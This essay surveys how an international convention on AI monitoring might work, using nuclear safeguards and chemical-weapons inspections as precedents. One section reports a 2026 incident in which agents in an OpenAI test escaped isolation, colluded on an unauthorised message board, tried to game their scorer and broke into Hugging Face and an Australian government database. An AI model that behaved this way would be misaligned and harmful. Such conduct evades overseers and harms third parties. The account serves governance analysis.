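# An international convention on AI monitoring: what it could require, who could run it and why states would join

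## What a convention on AI monitoring would have to settle

A convention on AI monitoring would be a treaty under which states let an international body collect information about the development of advanced AI on their territory. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted or sketched one, borrowing mostly from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. As of December 2026, no such convention exists, and governments disagree about whether there should be one.

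The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. How developers build these models greatly affects what an outside body could learn about them.

### Why the proposals start with chips

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. The developer starts with random values and feeds the model text in fragments called tokens. The model guesses each next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and program. The developer then sets the model tasks and reinforces whatever behaviour led to success. This phase, called reinforcement learning, does much to turn a text predictor into an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, running programs and using other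 software.

All of this takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb for the first phase is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the total compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For a model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, and 20 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 9,500 years to perform them. A developer with 35,000 such chips would finish in about a hundred days.

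Those chips are the part of AI development that an outsider can see. A handful of companies design them, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. A data centre that holds 35,000 of them draws tens of megawatts, so it needs a large grid connection and a cooling plant that is visible on satellite images. Code, training data and finished weights, by contrast, are files. Someone can send a copy across a border in minutes and still keep the original, and an inspector who finds one copy cannot prove that there isn't another.

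Compute is still only a proxy for what states worry about. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The chips that train a model can also serve its users, and nobody can tell which they are doing by counting them.

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate activities, though people often confuse them. Monitoring is the regular collection of information, such as a quarterly declaration of how many chips a data centre holds. Verification is the use of that information to judge whether a state is keeping its commitments. If a state declares 35,000 chips and a visiting team counts 50,000, somebody has to decide whether the difference is a clerical error or a violation. Enforcement is how other states respond to a violation. A treaty can assign these activities to different bodies, or it can provide only for monitoring, since a government that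 would never let foreigners judge its conduct might still agree to file declarations.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Governments negotiate and adopt a text, and states may then sign it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it need not yet carry out the treaty's duties. A state usually gives full consent by ratifying the treaty, after getting whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, agreements that a president submits as treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The treaty enters into force, and binds the states that have ratified it, once a set number have done so. Some treaties also name particular states that must be among them. Arms-control treaties commonly allow a member to withdraw after a few months'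 notice.

The whole sequence often takes years, which is too slow for a technology that changes within months. One remedy is a framework convention, which sets general duties, creates institutions and leaves the details to later protocols.

Once a treaty is in force, two institutions carry out most of its work. The conference of the parties, a meeting of all member states, makes the main decisions, such as approving the budget, adopting new rules and, in many treaties, judging whether members comply. The secretariat, the permanent staff, receives declarations, keeps the records, prepares the meetings and, in some treaties, sends out inspectors. A conference that meets once a year cannot deal with a four-day emergency, so the drafters have to decide how much the secretariat may do without the conference's approval and whether to set up a smaller council of members between the two.

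### Seven questions for the drafters

A monitoring convention would need its own answer to each of the questions below, though weapons treaties already contain answers to most of them.

1. What does the body monitor? It could count chips, register data centres, record training runs, test finished models for dangerous capabilities, or collect reports of incidents. Chips are the easiest to count. Tests come closer to the danger itself, but the tester needs access to the model.
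2. What triggers a duty? Some drafts use a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which a developer must report, seek permission or stop. The developer can work out the figure before training begins, which is the great merit of the method, and the line goes out of date as training methods improve. A test result or an incident says more about risk and arrives later.
3. Who inspects? The secretariat could employ inspectors, or it could rely on national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. States could also do without inspectors and trust to national technical means, their own satellites and sensors. If there are inspectors, may one member demand a visit at short notice to a site in another (a challenge inspection)?
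4. How do the owners protect their secrets? The weights of a frontier model fit on a few disks, and a thief who has them has most of what the developer paid for. Arms-control lawyers offer managed access, meaning rules that let inspectors check a site while its owner shields unrelated secrets.
5. What follows a breach? Members might suspend the offender's vote, cut off its benefits, restrict trade with it or refer it to the UN Security Council. The last of these is of little use against the United States or China, since each holds a veto there.
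6. Who must join before the treaty binds anyone? Without the two leading AI states the body would watch very little of the frontier. If the text makes their ratification a condition, either of them can keep it from ever taking effect.
7. Who pays? States usually divide such costs by a scale that follows national income. A levy on developers would spare treasuries, at the price of making the inspectors depend on the companies they inspect.

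### An incident that a reporting duty might cover

Incidents are harder to define in advance than anything else a body could monitor. The best-documented case so far dates from July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills, roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a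 non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

Hugging Face, the victim, spoke first, announcing in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know whose system it was or, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, which model the agents used. At least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. METR's investigation came out on 26 August.

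A treaty that covered only chips and training runs would have missed this incident, because the agents misbehaved during a test of models that already existed. A duty to report incidents might have caught it, but the drafters would need to specify when that duty begins. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's data, dated the attack from 9 to 13 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues dated the start of the agents' joint activity to 8 July and the start of the attack proper to 11 July. A duty that begins when the developer becomes aware of an incident would not have covered that first week.

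The content of a report matters as much as its timing. According to The Decoder's summary of its proposal, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could supply the basic facts sooner. A convention could likewise require a short notice within days and a full account later. The later account can be more accurate. Early accounts said the agents were stealing the test's answers, and only after reading the transcripts did Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

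Their access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. They spent six days on its premises over three visits, and the company could redact any non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they flag in the text. Their remit did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They stand by their conclusions but admit that fear of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders influenced judgment calls in the drafting. They deserve credit for admitting this, and the admission is the best argument for guaranteeing such access in law.

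The convention would also have to settle which incidents count as international. Both companies in the July case are American, but on 23 September the Australian prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into his government's database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The number of incidents is also a difficulty. METR had already documented 44 cases, across several companies, of agents acting against their users' intentions, and a secretariat that received every such case from every developer would need a way to sort the serious from the trivial.

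### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United Nations has moved slowly on AI. It convened an advisory body in 2023, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). Neither the panel nor the dialogue has inspectors. The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025).

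The tone changed after the summer of 2026. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that September's General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022, according to a count cited by the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists the requests of the four outsiders who spoke. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to verify commitments and common tests for misuse and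 loss of control. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share the full records of what their agents do. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

The heads of two leading American developers asked for much of what a monitoring convention would contain. It is less clear how far they would accept its burdens. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models within a week of calling for a slower pace.

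The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News, and he gave the American lead over China as a reason. His science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States does not seem to reject every exchange of information, since the Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among that week's developments.

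China's position is less clear. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, and China has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Shang and Tan's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Council for closer international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese answers that day as opposite. Fu also warned against technological blocs and "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A state that does not oppose oversight in general may still refuse to admit inspectors to a data centre.

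Among the other permanent members, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when his country leads the G20 in 2027. France wants states to write common rules within the UN and to build a global mechanism for governing AI. According to Shang and Tan, Russia's representative argued that each state should decide on its own controls. Taken literally, that position is hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate.

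Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. A framework need not be a treaty. He did call for a legally binding instrument in that speech, but on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

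One year looks short given that states have discussed those weapons for more than a decade, since 2017 mainly in a group of governmental experts that works by consensus. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in 2025 the group was still arguing over whether to include the word "lethal" in its description of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it, and most other states wanted to remove it. Bruun and colleagues link the dispute to the states' interest in how many of their own weapons a future instrument would cover. Whoever has to define a "frontier model" for a treaty should expect the same argument over how many of each state's data centres the treaty would cover.

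## Nuclear safeguards: the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most plans for monitoring AI take their structure from nuclear arms control, where states have argued over definitions and inspectors since the 1950s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It uses accounts of the material, seals, cameras and inspections, together called safeguards.

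Safeguards focus on two materials, enriched uranium and plutonium. Every known nuclear weapon contains at least one of them, and both give off radiation that instruments can detect. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent. To raise the share, a state needs an enrichment plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel. To obtain it, a state has to dissolve the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant and separate out the plutonium chemically.

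### An agency first, a treaty later

President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Its statute took effect in 1957 and required it to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. Inspectors could visit only what the agency had supplied or what states had chosen to submit, so a state could join without opening its own reactors.

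The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made safeguards compulsory for most of its members. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its civil programme.

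The NPT has only eleven articles, and none sets out what an inspector may do inside a plant. Those rules are in a separate agreement between each state and the IAEA, based on a common model. The finer details are in annexes, which the two sides can revise without changing the treaty. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have narrower agreements that cover particular facilities and items. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to volunteer for safeguards and may later withdraw material, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

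The order in which the IAEA gained its responsibilities matters for AI. Governments founded the agency when they could agree on little more than promoting peaceful nuclear technology. It already had inspectors and procedures when the NPT greatly expanded its role thirteen years later.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

An NPT member without nuclear weapons that decides to build an enrichment plant must first declare it and send the agency the design. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) explains that the state must now report the plant as soon as it decides to build, whereas the original rule let it wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings and choose where to measure what goes in and out.

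Once the plant runs, its operator keeps accounts of nuclear material much as a bank keeps accounts of money. About once a year the operator takes stock, and inspectors test a simple balance:

MUF = B + R − S − E

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". B is the stock at the start of the period, R the material received, S the material shipped and E the stock at the end. A plant that starts with 1,000 kg, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should hold 1,020 kg. If the count finds 1,015 kg, inspectors have to work out whether somebody took the other 5 kg, a scale was wrong or powder settled in the pipes. The accounts of large plants that handle powders and liquids never balance exactly. If a plant separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, 80 kg could go missing unnoticed, which the agency considers enough for ten bombs.

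Inspectors use seals and cameras to keep their earlier findings reliable between visits. If they measured a container last year and find its seal intact, they do not need to measure it again. On a routine inspection they compare the plant's accounting records with the agency's copies, count items, measure some of them, take samples and review the camera footage. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists the tricks they look for, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material that one plant borrows from another during the inspection.

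The secretariat then draws a conclusion about each state every year. If a question remains unresolved, the director general takes it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board decides by vote whether a state has failed to comply. It can suspend the agency's assistance and recommend that the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, suspend the state's membership rights. It can also report the state to the UN Security Council.

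*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses that the IAEA can inspect and evaluate but cannot punish. Enforcement therefore depends on what the strongest states want. The five permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto, are also the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

### How much material, and how often inspectors come

The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. How quickly the agency aims to detect a diversion roughly follows the conversion time.

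| Material | One significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual detection target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

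These targets determine how often inspectors visit, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center explains. Inspectors check a store of highly enriched uranium about once a month, while a yearly check can be enough for fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor. A state that removed 25 kg of highly enriched uranium the day after an inspection could have the metal parts for a weapon before the inspectors came back. But the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

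The significant quantity also determines how many items inspectors have to measure. For example, a store might hold 200 sealed cans, each with 1.25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. To divert 25 kg, one significant quantity, a state would have to empty 20 cans and refill them with something harmless. An inspector who measures 7 cans at random has a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one refilled can, and measuring 21 raises the chance to nine in ten. If the significant quantity were half as large, the state would need to empty only 10 cans, and the inspector would have to measure about 40 to have the same nine-in-ten chance.

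### What members receive, and what India did with it

Non-nuclear states received commitments in return for accepting these obligations. Article IV of the NPT confirms their right to civil nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, a promise that many non-nuclear states regard as broken.

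The agency supports Article IV through technical cooperation, which includes help with cancer treatment, food safety and water management. It expects this programme to receive €129.1 million in 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). The regular budget is €442.1 million, and total resources would come to about €759 million if donors funded everything the regular budget leaves out. Verification takes €171.4 million, or 39 per cent of the operating budget. The agency has 180 member states and roughly 2,500 staff, of whom a few hundred are inspectors. In 2024 the inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA.

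The sums are modest, and members still pay late. In June 2026 the agency had only enough cash to operate until mid-August, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year. An AI inspectorate funded the same way would be open to the same pressure from the states it inspects.

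The bargain also creates a security risk. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in 1956 and for which the United States had provided heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their help for peaceful purposes, but neither had secured international inspections. Indian engineers separated the plutonium in their own plant, and the government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which allowed it to claim that it had kept its promise.

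India had never joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for sensitive sales. Inspections at CIRUS would probably have revealed the diversion, but India would still have had the reactor and what its engineers had learned from it. An NPT member can exploit the same weakness by learning to enrich uranium under full inspection and then leaving the treaty on three months' notice.

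### Iraq, North Korea and the limits of a declaration

Until 1991 inspectors checked what states declared and little else. Iraq, an NPT member, let them visit its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, and its nuclear material accounts balanced. Meanwhile Iraqi engineers worked on a secret enrichment programme at other sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. They also learned that Iraq had planned, after invading Kuwait, to take enriched uranium out of its safeguarded reactor fuel before inspectors could return.

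In 1993 the agency began overhauling its safeguards to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. According to the glossary, it could take some of the new measures under its existing powers. The rest needed new consent from states, which they could give by adopting the Additional Protocol, a model text from 1997. A state that adopts the protocol also reports its uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of special equipment, and nuclear-related research that involves no nuclear material. It admits inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and lets them wipe surfaces for particles left by past nuclear work. It can protect commercial secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors see.

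The secretariat can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, only if the state has the protocol in force. For 2025 it reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The protocol is voluntary, and a table for 2024 from Japan's atomic research agency, JAEA, lists 45 states that had accepted full safeguards without it.

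North Korea tested the agency's new readiness to look beyond declarations. It joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in 1992, when it declared just under 100 grams of separated plutonium. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States supplied satellite pictures of two suspected waste sites, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. A deal with the United States froze its reactors from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration within months of their first visits, but the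 Security Council imposed no sanctions until the year of the test.

### Iran since 2025

Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002, and in 2006 the Board reported the country to the Security Council. Sanctions followed. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and very intrusive inspections in return for relief from the sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early notice of new plants.

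On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The UK government (2026) later explained that Board members had held off reporting the breach to the Security Council to give Iran more time. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

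The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what happened next. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September it agreed with the agency in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and that autumn inspectors visited several undamaged sites. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against the country. New American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped the inspections again. When they resumed in June, inspectors reached only the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

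The worst gap concerns uranium. Just before the war, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, and it had verified all but 8 kg of that. This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. In commercial satellite images, they saw regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but they could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. They also do not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran announced that plant the day before the first strikes, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began.

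On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Council met on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any sanctions.

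*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of late November, inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, and the IAEA saw no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed plants. Members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

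Drafters of an AI treaty should consider Iran's reasons for resisting inspections. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Tehran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites, and that it insists the agency keep what it learns confidential. The argument has some merit, although it is also convenient for a state with something to hide. An attacker could use an accurate list of a country's nuclear sites to choose targets, and could use a register of its largest data centres in the same way.

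### How far the comparison with AI holds

By 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had both suggested an agency for AI along the lines of the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, answered that nuclear control relies on special physical materials. A state cannot make a weapon without them, and inspectors can expose hidden work from minute traces. AI, by contrast, is general-purpose software that anyone can copy, and openly released models spread it further. Afina and Lewis would rather have regulators approve AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. They would also like an international scientific panel similar to the one on climate change.

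They are right about copying. The balance equation works because a kilogram of material that leaves one store has to be somewhere else. Model weights can be copied while the original stays in place, so a ledger of them would never show a shortage. Nuclear-style accounting is therefore of little use once the weights exist.

AI's generality is a less decisive difference from nuclear technology. Backovsky and Bryson point out in *Going Nuclear?* that the IAEA already deals with uses of nuclear technology in medicine, farming and law enforcement. But its inspectors can tell civil uranium from the dangerous kind by measuring the uranium-235 content, which is 4.5 per cent in the fuel at Bushehr and up to 60 per cent in Iran's missing stock. Chips can't be tested this way, so an AI inspector would have to learn something about what they compute as well as how many there are.

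The private ownership of AI is more a practical problem for inspection than an objection in principle. IAEA inspectors already enter private installations, and the state is responsible for giving them access. But a visitor to an AI company could carry away much of its value on a few disks, which is not possible at an enrichment plant.

Backovsky and Bryson reply mainly that computation is physical too. It needs space, energy and advanced chips, and American export controls on those chips already resemble the controls on nuclear equipment. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate items. An inspector can count them and read their serial numbers, without the measurement error that hides 80 kg of plutonium in a reprocessing plant. A data centre could still use old tricks, such as borrowing chips from another for the day of the count. Inspectors would also have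 to check a first declaration against years of unrecorded history, as they did in North Korea, because companies have already sold a great many advanced chips without any international register.

The number of chips that counts as a significant quantity would also keep changing. The IAEA has used 8 kg for plutonium for decades because plutonium's physical properties stay the same, but the computation needed to train a model can fall as methods improve. The training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP occupies 35,000 chips for about a hundred days, so a developer with 3,500 hidden chips would need almost three years for it. If better methods cut the required computation to a tenth, the developer would finish in a hundred days, and a threshold of 35,000 chips would be too high to catch it. The Board of an AI agency would need the power to revise its figures quickly, without asking every member to ratify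 the change.

The politics also differ. Wasil notes that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the danger of atomic weapons before governments founded the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about the gravest risks from AI. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has since given governments a real incident to debate, though it was far less destructive than the bombings.

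Some of the IAEA's functions don't depend on tracking a material like uranium, so they could have equivalents for AI. Wasil mentions its emergency centre, which shares information during a nuclear crisis and lets states ask for help. The duty to report accidents arose from the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires members to give early notice of accidents whose effects may cross a border. A similar duty for AI would suit incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

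Backovsky and Bryson want AI governance to copy the IAEA's independence above all. They cite Mohamed ElBaradei, who as its director general in 2003 contradicted the United States before the Security Council over weapons in Iraq. A secretariat needs that kind of independence if states are to believe its findings.

Independence does not make up for missing access, however, and the NPT gives the agency the least access in the nuclear-weapon states. JAEA's table lists ten facilities under safeguards across all five. That was tolerable for a treaty meant to stop other states from acquiring the bomb. The most capable AI models come from the United States and China, so a convention that gave its leading powers the same exemption would send inspectors mainly to countries without frontier models.

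## Chemical weapons: inspecting private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for monitoring AI developers, because its inspectors regularly visit ordinary factories owned by companies. The inspectors work for the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention took effect in 1997 and binds all its members, including the United States, Russia and China, to the same ban. *Chemical weapons and security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 193 member states as of December 2025. By 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

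### What a chemical company has to declare

The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, because industry needs many dangerous chemicals that a simple ban would outlaw. Phosgene, for example, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Any toxic chemical, including one not yet invented, counts as a weapon unless its owner keeps it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, in amounts that fit that use.

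Inspectors cannot observe a purpose, however, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what companies must report. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text, sets these thresholds:

| Category | Example | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 g | Every declared facility | 24–72 hours |
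| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

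The last category exists because a pesticide factory may have the equipment and skills to make nerve agents, even if it has never handled a listed chemical.

Companies report to an office in their own government, the national authority, which passes the figures to the treaty organisation in The Hague. Inspectors then check that a plant matches its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A visit to a Schedule 3 plant lasts at most 24 hours. Government escorts go with the inspectors. In its guide, India's National Authority CWC tells escorts to protect the company's confidential information and to clear up ambiguities.

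The treaty also limits how many of these inspections a country must accept each year. For the last two categories in the table, the maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, capped at 20. A country with 100 sites receives at most eight inspections a year. One with 1,000 sites receives at most 20, an average of no more than one inspection per site every 50 years.

A treaty binds states and cannot by itself punish a company, so each member must make the ban part of its criminal law. Even Kiribati, a small Pacific island state, has an act that creates the offences, obliges people to supply information and gives international inspectors access. The United States used its own law to weaken its obligations. Its 1998 implementing act lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty gives members no such right. The act also forbids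 inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Congress could weaken US obligations under an AI treaty in the same way.

### The Council and the secretariat

An Executive Council of 41 states supervises the OPCW between the yearly conferences. Each region has a fixed number of Council seats, and some of these go to the states with the most advanced chemical industries, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements to find lessons for AI. Substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority.

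The technical secretariat has around 500 staff and a budget of €82.9 million for 2026 (OPCW, 2025), less than a fifth of the IAEA's regular budget. About €33 million goes to verification. When the conference approved the budget, 32 members were behind with their payments. The secretariat plans 210 industry inspections in 2026. The Indian delegation objected that 241 had been normal before the pandemic (*Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, 2025), and the plan for 2027 returns to that number.

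OPCW inspectors can normally stay for only seven years, so the organisation regularly brings in new people and loses experienced ones. Since November 2024 the director-general has been allowed to rehire former inspectors. The OPCW job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)*, which closed in February 2026, listed estimated pay of $8,727 a month. AI companies pay experienced engineers several times as much, so an AI inspectorate on this pay scale would struggle to hire people who understand what they are inspecting.

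### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine visits go only to declared plants. To deal with hidden ones, the treaty lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, considers this the most significant part of the treaty.

Suppose one state suspects that a company in another state is making nerve agent in an undeclared plant. The treaty annex reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out most of the procedure that follows.

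1. **Request.** The accusing state tells the Council and the director-general where the site is, what it suspects and why. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. If it does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
2. **Notice.** The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The team may not include nationals of either state.
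3. **Perimeter.** The accused state may dispute the boundary of the site and propose a wider one. It must still bring the team there within 36 hours of landing, after which the argument over the boundary can last another 72. Meanwhile the inspectors film and log the vehicles that leave, and may inspect them. They may not search people or private cars.
4. **Access.** The accused state must let the team inside within 108 hours of landing. The inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the accused state agrees.
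5. **Report.** The team delivers preliminary findings within 72 hours of its return. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the secretariat to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The Council then considers whether there was a violation, and also whether the accuser abused its right.

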